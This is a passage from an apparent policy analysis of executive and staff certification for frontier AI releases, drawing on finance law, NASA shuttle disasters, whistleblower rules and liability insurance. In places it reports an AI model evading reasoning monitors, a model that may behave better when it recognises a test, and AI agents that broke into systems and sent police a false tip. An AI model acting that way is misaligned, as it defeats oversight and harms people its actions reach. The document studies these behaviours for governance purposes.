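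With the third statement, the outcome depends on what she did that week. If she asked the head of testing for a list of every failure and he left this one out, the statement is true, and he should be held responsible. If she read only a summary and knew that earlier summaries had omitted failures, she would struggle to call her inquiry reasonable. She would most likely have heard about the problem before launch under this wording, although the process claim looks stricter.

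The bare belief claim is true, and it could still be true if the tester had told her about the failure. She might decide that few people would think of splitting a question, and sincerely believe the safeguards were adequate. She would be lying only if she didn't believe it.

Investors have some protection against such statements. In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share offering can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. A law on AI certificates could adopt the same rule. The chief executive's statement of belief would then be misleading if it omitted that she had read only a summary.

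Suppose the tester had also emailed her on Thursday, asking to talk about the biological safeguards before she signed, and she had put off the call until after launch. The third statement would almost certainly be false, since ignoring the tester is not reasonable inquiry. Prosecutors could also argue wilful blindness, but they would have to persuade a jury that she thought a failure was highly probable, and one vague email might not be enough.

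### Do the limits empty the certificate?

The FTC's commissioners split three to two over the Facebook settlement, partly because they disagreed about the chief executive's certificate. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, called it "laudable, but limited". Zuckerberg would have to certify only that the company had followed the required procedures and that he was not aware of material non-compliance. Chopra added that Sarbanes-Oxley certificates at least rest on a measurable benchmark, the accounting rules.

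Chopra also pointed out that officers of a company under an FTC order must already take all reasonable steps to make it comply. He quoted a court's warning that a weaker duty would be "putting a premium on ignorance". An executive could truthfully certify that he knew of no problem and still have failed in that duty because he had not looked for problems.

In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*, the majority, Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), emphasised that the order would require Zuckerberg to receive a report on privacy risks every quarter, which would make it harder for him to claim "plausible deniability". They also said that a false certificate would expose him to civil and criminal penalties, citing the law against knowingly lying to a federal agency.

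The order has not settled the argument. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had not fully complied and proposed to tighten the order. It did not accuse Zuckerberg of signing a false certificate. According to an FTC hearing transcript (2024), the company's lawyer argued that the commission could not change the order without the company's consent.

An honest person would need a qualifier to certify an outcome, or any claim that one small mistake among thousands of tasks would falsify. New York's old rule came close to requiring such a claim, and several companies signed anyway, although the settlements don't show whether their officers were dishonest or just hadn't checked. But the usual defence of qualifiers, that nobody honest would sign without them, doesn't hold for every certificate. Europe's Qualified Persons check each batch against an approved specification and sign without a knowledge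 qualifier.

Which statements carry a qualifier therefore matters more than whether qualifiers are allowed. A chief executive needs one when she certifies that the list of failed tests is complete, since others compiled it, but not when she certifies that she read the list or questioned the people who ran the tests. Chopra's objection is strongest when a qualifier covers both kinds of statement, because the certificate then doesn't require her to have checked anything herself.

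## How do subordinates' certificates support the chief executive's signature?

A chief executive who certifies a list of failed tests depends on the people who compiled it, and many companies make those people sign too. In sub-certification, a subordinate signs a statement about her part of the work, and a more senior signer relies on it. The practice spread among American companies because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, although the act requires certificates only from the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) requires companies to have procedures that bring important information to those two officers in time for them to decide what to disclose, and sub-certification is one way to do that.

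### One quarter at the machinery maker

The machinery maker that recorded $40 million of sales its customers never agreed to ends its quarter on 31 March. If it is a large listed company, it has 40 days to file its report. In early April the controller, who runs the accounting department, sends a questionnaire to perhaps 20 managers. EY found that 79% of companies send theirs after the period ends, and most then allow two weeks or less for replies.

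A regional sales director might state that her staff matched every recorded sale to a signed order and that she knows of no side deal letting a customer cancel. The tax director signs for the tax figures, and the general counsel signs for lawsuits. Some signers vouch for the whole report, but a statement about the signer's own area is usually more useful because she can check it. In EY's survey, 85% of companies asked signers to acknowledge that they had complied with the controls in their area, and 58% asked about important events since the reporting period ended. Most companies (68%) sent everyone the same questions.

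Suppose the sales director finds three large orders without signatures. She can't sign her form without noting an exception, so she describes the problem. The controller and the company's lawyers find out how big it is and take it to the disclosure committee, a group of managers who review the draft report and decide what investors need to know. If the missing signatures reveal a serious weakness, the chief executive must also tell the audit committee and the outside auditors. The SEC recommends a disclosure committee but does not require one. FEI's *How Companies are Leveraging Their Disclosure Committees* found that nearly all respondents to its survey had one.

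In practice, the process for passing concerns upwards is often looser. EY found that 44% of companies ran sub-certification separately from the disclosure committee, and about a third had no formal process for vetting concerns. Many had rarely or never found a concern through sub-certification. Their accounts may already have been in good order by the time subordinates certified them, or people may not report their worries on a form. One company told EY that the process can prompt conversations and edits to the draft even when formal concerns are rare.

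### How common is it?

Sub-certification caught on quickly. In August 2003, a year after the act, IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* reported a survey of 555 corporate treasury and finance officials, more than two-thirds of whom had to certify information they supplied. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Companies Asking Financial Professionals to 'Subcertify' Financial Data*, companies asked them to vouch for items including account balances, notes to the accounts and the controls in their own departments.

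Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, reported that 24% of about 100 companies surveyed collected 11 to 20 sub-certificates for each report and 19% collected more than 50. In EY's survey of 102 companies in late 2025, those shares were 31% and 25%, and 92% of companies used sub-certification every quarter. Both surveys covered members of the same association of governance professionals, so they may overstate how common the practice is elsewhere.

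### What auditors make managers sign

The outside auditor must also obtain written representations from management under AS 2805, a standard of the PCAOB, the American regulator of audit firms. The chief executive and finance chief normally make these in a letter they sign at the end of the audit. Among other things, they state that they have made all financial records available. That statement covers even records too small to matter, so hiding a minor ledger would make it false.

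If managers refuse to sign their letter to the auditor, the auditor can't give a clean opinion and, under the PCAOB's rule, will ordinarily give no opinion or withdraw. A signed letter counts as evidence, but the auditor must still test the accounts. Sub-certification has no such built-in test, so a chief executive may collect 20 forms without checking any of them.

### What the forms are worth in court

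Sub-certificates are evidence of what the chief executive did before she signed, but they do not transfer her legal duty. If the $40 million is discovered, she can produce 20 clean forms and argue that she had no reason to doubt the sales. That helps her against a charge of lying, but it helps against a charge of carelessness mainly if she read the forms and followed up on odd answers.

FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that junior managers' signatures do not replace the officer's own diligence. In Compliance Week, the lawyer Stephen Poss criticised executives who think "a stack of subcertifications" entitles them to sign. Carlos Abarca of TSB had a supplier's written assurance, but the regulator still fined him for failing to ask whether the work was finished.

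Subordinates' certificates can also count against the chief executive, since an exception that she read and ignored is evidence that she knew of the problem. They are useless if the signers are part of the fraud, as five finance chiefs were at HealthSouth.

A subordinate who signs a false form does not break section 302, which applies only to the top officers. She could lose her job, and she could be liable for fraud or for falsifying the company's books.

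The Federal Trade Commission's order on Facebook is more lenient toward the chief executive, because it lets Mark Zuckerberg rely solely on his own knowledge, staff certificates and certain reports. A law on AI launches would have to choose between these approaches. Letting executives rely on staff would make more of them willing to sign, but it would give them less reason to question what their staff had signed.

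### A cascade for a model release

An AI developer could build a similar chain of certificates, or cascade, below the executive who releases a model. The table gives one version for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Loss-of-control evaluations test whether a model deceives people, evades oversight or acts outside its limits.

| Signer | What she could state | What she relies on others for |
|---|---|---|
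| Biological evaluations | "We ran every test in the protocol on the release version. These are the results, including failures." | Safeguards that block the dangerous answers her team found |
| Cyber evaluations | "We tested the model with its safeguards off. These are the most serious attacks it completed." | Security that contains the model during tests |
| Loss-of-control evaluations | "We list every case of cheating or evasion, and every sign that the model recognised a test." | Monitoring that catches what the tests missed |
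| Security | "These people can copy the weights. These are the known routes out of our test environments." | The evaluators' account of how the model tries to get out |
| Safeguards | "The released filters are the ones we tested. Testers got past them in these ways, and these remain open." | A complete list of what the filters must block |
| Monitoring | "Our monitors cover these uses from launch, and someone who can restrict the model sees urgent alerts within an hour." | Evidence that this model can't easily fool the monitors |

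All six subordinates can check their own statements, and none has to promise that the model is safe. The executive would certify that she had received all six certificates, read the exceptions, and settled or disclosed each one.

The timing of certificates would matter more than it does for financial accounts, because a model can change up to the last day before launch. If the safeguards team replaces a filter on Thursday, its Tuesday certificate no longer describes the model that launches on Friday. Each certificate should identify the exact version it covers and lapse when that version changes.

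### How many certificates will be wrong?

Suppose the heads of the six teams and one senior engineer under each head sign 12 certificates, each covering different facts. Everyone is honest, but each certificate has a 3% chance of containing an unnoticed error. The 3% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rate.

If each of 12 certificates has a 3% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.97^12, or about 31%. An executive who certified that they were all correct, without a knowledge qualifier, would be wrong in nearly one launch in three, even if nobody had lied. With 50 signers, the chance would be 78%. Cutting each signer's error rate to 1% would reduce the figure for 12 signers to 11%, which is a good reason to spend time checking certificates instead of collecting more of them.

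However, errors often share a cause. Suppose all 12 teams run their tests on the same software, and there is a 2% chance that a fault in it makes every certificate wrong. Each signer also has about a 1% chance of making a separate mistake, so any one certificate is still wrong about 3% of the time. Compared with independent errors at the same 3% rate, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong falls from about 31% to about 13%, but the chance that all 12 are wrong rises from practically zero to 2%. A company might survive one bad certificate because its other safeguards hold, but it may have no working safeguard left if all 12 are wrong.

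A shared cause of error also makes double-checking less useful. Two reviewers who each miss an error 10% of the time will both miss it only 1% of the time if they work independently, but could both miss it nearly 10% of the time if they read the same faulty log. At an AI developer, the worst shared cause might be the model itself. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, it could distort the biological, cyber and loss-of-control results at once, and collecting more signatures would not correct them.

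### Do people speak up less when others have signed?

FindLaw raises the risk that no one will know who is ultimately responsible. Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015) tested a version of this in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*. Participants considered a case in which a superior had committed fraud. In some versions he had signed a sub-certificate denying any fraud, and in others there was no sub-certificate. Participants felt less responsible for reporting him, and less inclined to do so, if he had signed. It made no difference whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its report. The experiment measured intentions, so real employees might act differently. But a junior tester who knows that a failure is missing from the list might also feel less responsible for reporting it if their boss has signed.

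Signing can also affect how hard people work. Vance (2010), in *Subcertification and Relationship Quality*, found that subordinates on good terms with their manager normally put more effort into an accounting estimate than those on bad terms, but put in less effort if they had to sub-certify. Perhaps they saw the form as a sign of distrust. An earlier version of the paper also reported that subordinates on bad terms worked harder when they had to sign, but the published abstract omits this finding.

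Subordinates also face pressure to certify without reporting problems. In the experiment in *Subordinates as the First Line of Defense against Biased Financial Reporting*, people who felt close to their manager gave him more biased estimates, even though doing so cost them money. Having previously signed a clean certificate may add to the pressure. CPA Practice Advisor (2016) describes an experiment by Ang and Cheng on managers who had chosen to continue a failing project. Those who had to certify their own conduct were more likely to continue it again at the next stage, apparently because stopping would have meant admitting they had been wrong.

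Senior people may resist pressure better. In *Reporting Concerns About Earnings Quality*, finance chiefs and controllers who saw warning signs in accounts were more likely to take them to the chief executive and, if that failed, outside the company. A developer could also reduce the pressure by replacing the clean form with one that requires every signer to describe the worst result her team saw. Reporting an exception would then no longer make anyone look difficult.

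### The gap nobody signs for

Six certificates can all be true and still leave a gap in what they cover. OpenAI's testers found that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors that read its written reasoning when told to evade them. The loss-of-control signer could have reported this accurately, and the monitoring signer could have truthfully certified that her monitors covered every use, without either of them certifying that the monitors worked on Astra.

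The right-hand column of the table is meant to expose such gaps. One person, perhaps the chief risk officer, would match each item in the column to a supporting certificate. If she found no match, she would have to get someone to sign for that item or report the gap to the chief executive. Finance offers little precedent for this, since risk departments provide sub-certificates at only 36% of the companies EY surveyed.

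### Checks from outside the chain

Someone who did not sign the certificates also needs to test them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a team that independently examines a developer's controls and reports directly to the board. Such a team could pick three of the 12 certificates and check the logs to see whether the tests ran on the release version. It could also examine matters that no certificate in the table covers, such as who can override a failed test.

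Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that audits of the model itself, which give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, also cost the most, go out of date fastest and delay releases the most. They may not be feasible for unreleased models that change quickly. In-house auditors pose less of a security risk than outsiders but raise more doubts about independence. Finance departments already have this problem, because internal audit staff provide sub-certificates at 59% of the companies in EY's survey, and an auditor who has signed for part of the work shouldn't also check it.

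*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, though they may also censor themselves. The reviews could create a false sense of security, and they would check only whether a company follows its safety framework, which may itself be inadequate. They also risk leaks, and the paper cites an insider who spotted a weakness during a cloud security review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data.

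*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels unfeasible for now. Until that changes, an outside auditor of a frontier model would need something like the representation letter used in financial audits. In it, the chief executive would state that the company had handed over every evaluation result for the release version, including those it considered minor. If she refused to sign, the auditor would have to withhold a clean report.

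## What happens when the person asked to sign has doubts?

When a subordinate refuses to sign a certificate, the company can often ask somebody else. That happened the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, took testimony from the main participants, so we know in unusual detail what happened to one engineer's doubts.

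### Certificates without the O-rings

NASA already required a chain of written certificates before each flight. Every contractor certified that its hardware was ready. NASA's project managers endorsed the certificates and passed them up to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. The chain ended with Jesse Moore, the associate administrator who chaired the final review. Joseph Kilminster, a vice president at Morton Thiokol, signed the certificate for the motors in the shuttle's booster rockets on 9 January. Six days later he and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, signed an endorsement.

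Neither document mentioned the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints in the boosters. Since 1982 NASA had listed them as parts that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if they failed. After a flight in 1985 damaged a seal, NASA placed a formal restriction on later launches, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

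The signers may have been honest. The commission concluded that managers at Thiokol and Marshall did not regard the damage as critical, so they left out something they thought unimportant.

### The night of 27 January

Forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. Allan McDonald, who directed the company's motor project and was in Florida for the launch, asked them to prepare their data and arranged a conference call with NASA. He wanted the engineers, not the programme managers, to make the decision.

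The engineers' best evidence came from a flight a year earlier, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Black soot had blown past the first seal in the joints. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the hardware, replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, but he couldn't quantify the danger when asked.

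Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against that advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objections. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

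With the line muted, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay. In Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, quietly asked whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four executives voted to launch without giving the engineers a vote.

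Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its motors were ready. That evening its managers instead tried to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. This reversal may have decided the outcome, because the evidence was too weak to prove either case.

When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy then asked for the recommendation in writing.

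### One refusal and one signature

In notes he gave the Rogers Commission, McDonald wrote that he had told Mulloy he would not sign the letter and that it would have to come from the plant. Kilminster signed it instead, and his fax reached Florida shortly before midnight. It recommended launching on 28 January and set no minimum temperature.

Later accounts make the refusal more dramatic. An obituary of McDonald on the KPBS website (2021) describes his job as signing and submitting an official form, and says he risked his career if he refused. But four weeks after the accident, McDonald told the Rogers Commission that contractors usually gave their last-minute approval orally, and that he had assumed he would have to sign because he was Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site. He also denied that his boss had overruled him. Mulloy testified that he did not know of anyone asking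 McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents.

If Mulloy was right, Kilminster was the usual signer. He had declined to recommend the launch about an hour earlier, yet his signature would have satisfied a law that required only that a senior officer sign. McDonald's refusal had no formal effect, because no rule required NASA to record it or wait.

McDonald kept arguing while he waited for the fax. He gave the NASA managers three reasons to cancel: the seals, the ice on the launch pad, and the storm at sea that would keep ships from recovering parts of the boosters. They promised to pass on his concerns. Mulloy then spoke to Aldrich about the ships but not about the dispute over the seals, which he considered settled at his own level. McDonald had missed part of the call while he was at the fax machine and assumed they had discussed the seals.

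At about five in the morning, Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had objected. Lucas did not tell Aldrich or Moore. He told the commission this was partly because he had seen a document signed by Kilminster. The signature had reassured him, and without it he might have asked more questions.

Another contractor, Rockwell, objected too unclearly to stop the launch. It had built the shuttle orbiter and worried that ice from the launch pad might strike it. Rockwell's representative told NASA that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly, but NASA managers did not take this as a refusal. The commission also found Rockwell's position ambiguous, although it criticised NASA for seeming to demand proof of danger.

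The commission concluded that NASA would very probably have postponed the launch if the people who made the decision had known all the facts.

### What NASA changed, and what it missed

The commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to NASA's administrator, a policy on who could lift launch restrictions, and recordings of the readiness reviews. NASA created the safety office in 1986 and continued to use flight readiness certificates.

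The shuttle flew 87 more missions before Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had punctured the shuttle's wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem, so the people who signed the certificates did not treat it as a reason to delay launch.

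In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that it had expected to find NASA's safety staff deeply engaged in the flight readiness review and in managing the mission, but found that they were not. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. One engineer drafted an email calling the decision borderline irresponsible but never sent it. As in 1986, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger.

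A better test of dissent came in June 2006. The foam known as the ice-frost ramps, which covered some brackets on the shuttle's tank, could still break off, and a new design had failed in a wind tunnel. Harwood (2006) reports in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that NASA's engineers rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning they thought the foam would probably cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. NASA planned only about 17 more.

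Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, declined to endorse the launch of Discovery. O'Connor wrote on the certificate, "I am no go based on loss of vehicle risk", according to Spaceflight Now. He added that he would not appeal the decision of the administrator, Michael Griffin, who had accepted the risk. Griffin reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. O'Connor admitted that launching the rescue shuttle would be a hard decision because it would have the same foam.

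Discovery flew in July and landed safely, though one safe flight could not show who was right. The refusals had not stopped the launch, but O'Connor had voted "no go" partly to push the decision up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. That worked, because Griffin heard the objections directly from the objectors and accepted the risk himself. NASA published the documents.

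NASA's project rules now provide for formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, and take the dispute to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator.

### Who else could sign?

A refusal to sign can stop a launch only if no one else at the company can sign. A European drug company's chief executive, for example, can't sign in place of its Qualified Person. The final text of California's SB 1047 allowed any officer at or above the rank of chief technology officer to sign, so another executive could have replaced one who refused. American laws now in force don't require an executive's signature for a release, so an AI executive's refusal to sign doesn't legally block it. At OpenAI, the leadership can decide without its safety group's recommendation.

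With an absolute veto, one overcautious evaluator could keep a useful model off the market indefinitely, and a company could avoid that by appointing someone compliant. NASA's 2006 arrangement is a better precedent for most cases. If the usual signer refused, nobody else could sign until her reasons were attached and a named superior had accepted the risk in writing.

### Would outsiders find out?

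The Challenger engineers' objections became public only because seven people died and a commission investigated. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a model, summarizing its risk assessments and their results and stating how far outside evaluators were involved. The report doesn't have to disclose internal objections, such as the head of biological testing advising against the release.

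A company would probably break SB 53's ban on misleading statements if it claimed its safety staff were unanimous when one of them had refused to sign. Saying nothing about the staff's views would be safer for the company. A law could close this gap by requiring the report to disclose any refusal and the reasons for it, with the security redactions SB 53 already allows.

### Can the company punish her?

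At a closed hearing, McDonald was shocked to hear a NASA official gloss over Thiokol's first recommendation, according to the NPR reporter Berkes. McDonald told the commission what had happened, and Thiokol demoted him. The company promoted him and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters after members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, which is help that few dissenters can count on.

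SB 53 gives staff at frontier developers more protection than McDonald had. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, any employee may report a violation of the act to the authorities or to a manager with power over them. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. An employee can sue if the company retaliates, and the law shifts the burden of proof to the company.

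Those rules cover disclosure, not refusal to sign, but California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. An evaluator who refused to sign a statement about catastrophic risk that she knew was false would have a good case, because SB 53 bans such statements.

Her position would be weaker if she were merely unsure, as McDonald was. She is protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law only if she has reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial" and stems from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Boisjoly couldn't quantify his fears about a rocket that had flown 24 times, and a tester would find it even harder to quantify fears about a new model. LawAI worries that the high threshold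 will discourage people from speaking up.

Staff may use the act's anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger. But a refusal to sign can't be anonymous, and LawAI points out that an employee whose name leaks must still meet the stricter reasonable-cause test to be protected from retaliation.

The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's lawsuit is the greater deterrent. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and LawAI notes that developers often use contractors to attack and evaluate their models. The European rule for device makers' experts is more protective in one respect, because it covers an expert who does her job properly even if she cannot show that a disaster was likely.

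### Who has to pass the objection on?

NASA's programme rules required managers to report critical problems upwards. But the managers whose judgement the engineers were disputing also decided whether the problem was critical. A duty to report disagreement should apply whenever a signer refuses, whatever her manager thinks of her reasons.

Challenger launched less than 15 hours after the main conference call began. The quarterly reports on staff concerns under SB 53 could easily reach a developer's directors weeks after a release. The act also doesn't require a company to warn the state about a danger that an employee has identified but that has not yet caused harm. The employee may warn the Attorney General directly, but LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company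 change course.

The developers' rules mostly concern breaches of company policy. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, promised to protect them from retaliation, and gave them a way to raise complaints about the officer with the board. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets employees raise concerns about violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the safety group's recommendation. Neither document requires a launch to wait until an objection is resolved.

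An evaluator at either company might believe that everyone had followed the policy but that the model was still too dangerous to release. The most useful change for her would be a space on the release form to write "no go" and give her reasons. The company would have to send the form to the chief executive, the board's safety committee and the outside evaluator before launch.

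## Who pays when a certificate proves false?

Suppose an AI developer's chief executive certifies that her model's safeguards passed every test. A regulator discovers that they failed one and fines her $2 million. Her company or an insurer might pay the fine for her. A legislature that wants certification to change how executives behave has to decide whether to allow that.

### What a Delaware company may pay

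Section 145 of the Delaware Code governs how companies incorporated in the state, including OpenAI and Anthropic, may indemnify their officers, or cover their legal costs and liabilities. If an outsider such as a regulator or an injured person brings the case, the company may pay the officer's legal fees, judgments, fines and settlements if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed her conduct was at least not opposed to the company's interests. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful.

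The company therefore could not properly pay the $2 million if she knew about the failed test, but it probably could if she had merely been careless. This affects which mental state a legislature should require. A law against knowing lies mostly catches people whom the company is not allowed to reimburse, while a law against carelessness also catches many honest people, whose companies may pay nearly all the fines unless the legislature forbids it.

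The company judges whether the executive who signed the certificate acted in good faith. Directors who are not parties to the case usually decide, though they can leave the decision to independent lawyers or the shareholders. A settlement, or even a conviction, does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith. If the executive settles without admitting anything, directors who backed the launch can conclude that she acted in good faith.

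The rules are stricter when shareholders sue an executive on the company's behalf. The company may then pay her legal costs but not the damages, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains. Paying the damages would return to her the money the company had just won. If a court finds her liable to the company, she needs the court's permission to recover even her costs.

Officers who win their cases, as Richard Scrushy did at his HealthSouth trial, have a right to have the company pay their legal costs. Delaware gives this right only to certain officers, such as the chief executive, finance chief and chief legal officer. A chief technology officer, whom California's SB 1047 would have allowed to sign the certificate, qualifies only if securities filings name her among the best-paid executives or she has agreed in writing to be sued in Delaware. Otherwise, she depends on the company's bylaws or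 her contract, which at large companies usually promise payment whenever the law allows it. The company normally can't withdraw a promise in its bylaws after the events that led to the case.

The company can also pay the executive's lawyers while the case continues, if she promises to repay the money should she turn out not to be entitled to it. After years of litigation, the company may recover little of that money.

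### Claims that a company's charter can rule out

Since August 2022, section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* has also let a company's charter exculpate senior officers, which frees them from paying damages to shareholders for carelessness. The protection applies only if the charter provides it, and it cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain. Officers also remain liable in suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, so the change mainly protects them from shareholders' direct claims, which JD Supra's *Delaware Extends Exculpation Rights to Senior Officers* describes as common in mergers. The National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* (2023) notes that a court can still issue an injunction.

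An exculpation clause in the company's charter would do little to protect the executive with the failed test. A charter can't bind a regulator, a prosecutor or an injured stranger. Shareholders could still sue her on the company's behalf for a careless launch, even if the charter protected the directors who approved it.

### Directors' and officers' insurance

Delaware lets a company buy insurance for its officers even against liabilities that it could not pay itself. Directors' and officers' policies, known as D&O policies, usually have three parts:

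- Side A pays officers directly when the company can't pay for them, for example because it is bankrupt.
- Side B reimburses the company for what it has paid on their behalf.
- Side C covers the company's own liability, which at a listed company usually means claims by investors.

Large companies buy this cover in layers. One insurer might pay the first $10 million of a loss, a second the next $10 million, and so on up to a total limit. The three sides often share that limit, so a big claim against the company can use up money that its officers were counting on. Many companies therefore buy an extra layer of Side A cover. Side A also matters when shareholders sue on the company's behalf, because the company may not pay those damages.

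Insurers generally pay defence costs as they arise, and each payment reduces what is left for a settlement. Their policies exclude fraud, crime and illegal profit, but typically only once a final judgment that can't be appealed has established the misconduct. Delaware requires a similar exclusion when the insurer is a "captive", meaning an insurer owned by the firm it covers. One officer's fraud doesn't remove a captive's cover for her colleagues.

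Because the exclusion depends on a final judgment, an executive who lied about the test and settles before trial can usually keep her insurance cover. If she goes to trial and loses, the insurer may stop paying and demand its money back, which gives her a strong reason to settle.

Fines are harder to insure because many policies exclude them or cover them only where the law permits. The SEC also usually requires executives who settle to promise not to recover a penalty from their company or an insurer. An AI law could impose the same condition, but an executive's legal fees would still be covered.

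### How insurers have reacted to AI

The Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators to approve broad exclusions for AI, as summarised in Auger (2025), *Insurers Could Pull Back From AI Coverage*. They included AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, and Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately.

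Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that some of the requests were to exclude any claim resulting from AI in any form from D&O policies. Such an exclusion would make a D&O policy nearly worthless at a frontier developer, where almost any claim against an executive would involve AI.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes injuries and property damage linked to generative AI from general liability policies, according to The National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Those policies pay when a company harms outsiders, so the exclusion doesn't directly affect officers. But the same publication's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to directors and officers (D&O) insurance.

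Insurers have reason to be cautious because a single faulty model from a frontier developer could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, AI Central reports. But they can't easily price thousands of simultaneous claims with the same cause.

The break-ins by AI agents added to these worries. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder. The White House then ordered developers to disclose all such incidents. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) connects the incidents to growing support for holding developers liable regardless of fault.

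Insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Munich Re's policy for model errors pays at most $50 million. The head of the AI insurer Testudo said that developers would pay for cover worth billions, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

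Verisk is now considering exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to take their business elsewhere. Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, so its protest is unsurprising, but its size gives insurers a reason to listen. Cyber insurers, by contrast, now cover AI explicitly. Infosecurity Magazine warns that the limits can be low, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

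Many insurance policies exclude the insured company's intentional acts, and AI agents raise a new problem with these conduct exclusions. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents appeared to attack deliberately although nobody had told them to. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis of the break-in by the law firm Stewarts, argues that only a human can have intent, so an insurer should not treat an agent's attack as the company's own intentional wrong. No court seems to have decided the point. Stewarts expects similar disputes over directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance when directors are accused of mismanaging the risk or misleading shareholders about it.

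Chief executives at wealthy developers can probably ignore most of these exclusions when they face a modest fine, because the company can pay it. The exclusions matter more if a disaster bankrupts the company, or in shareholder suits where the company may not pay. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI* warns that boards could face such suits if they failed to demand proper oversight before deployment.

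The White House adviser David Sacks has suggested that insurance could give the voluntary accord of September 2026 some force, because an insurer might in some circumstances deny D&O cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the accord. An officer who feared this might fix the problem or discourage people from writing it down. A certificate would carry a similar risk for an officer whose company gave it to an insurer when applying for cover, because insurers can often cancel a policy they sold based on a false statement.

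### Taking back pay under Sarbanes-Oxley

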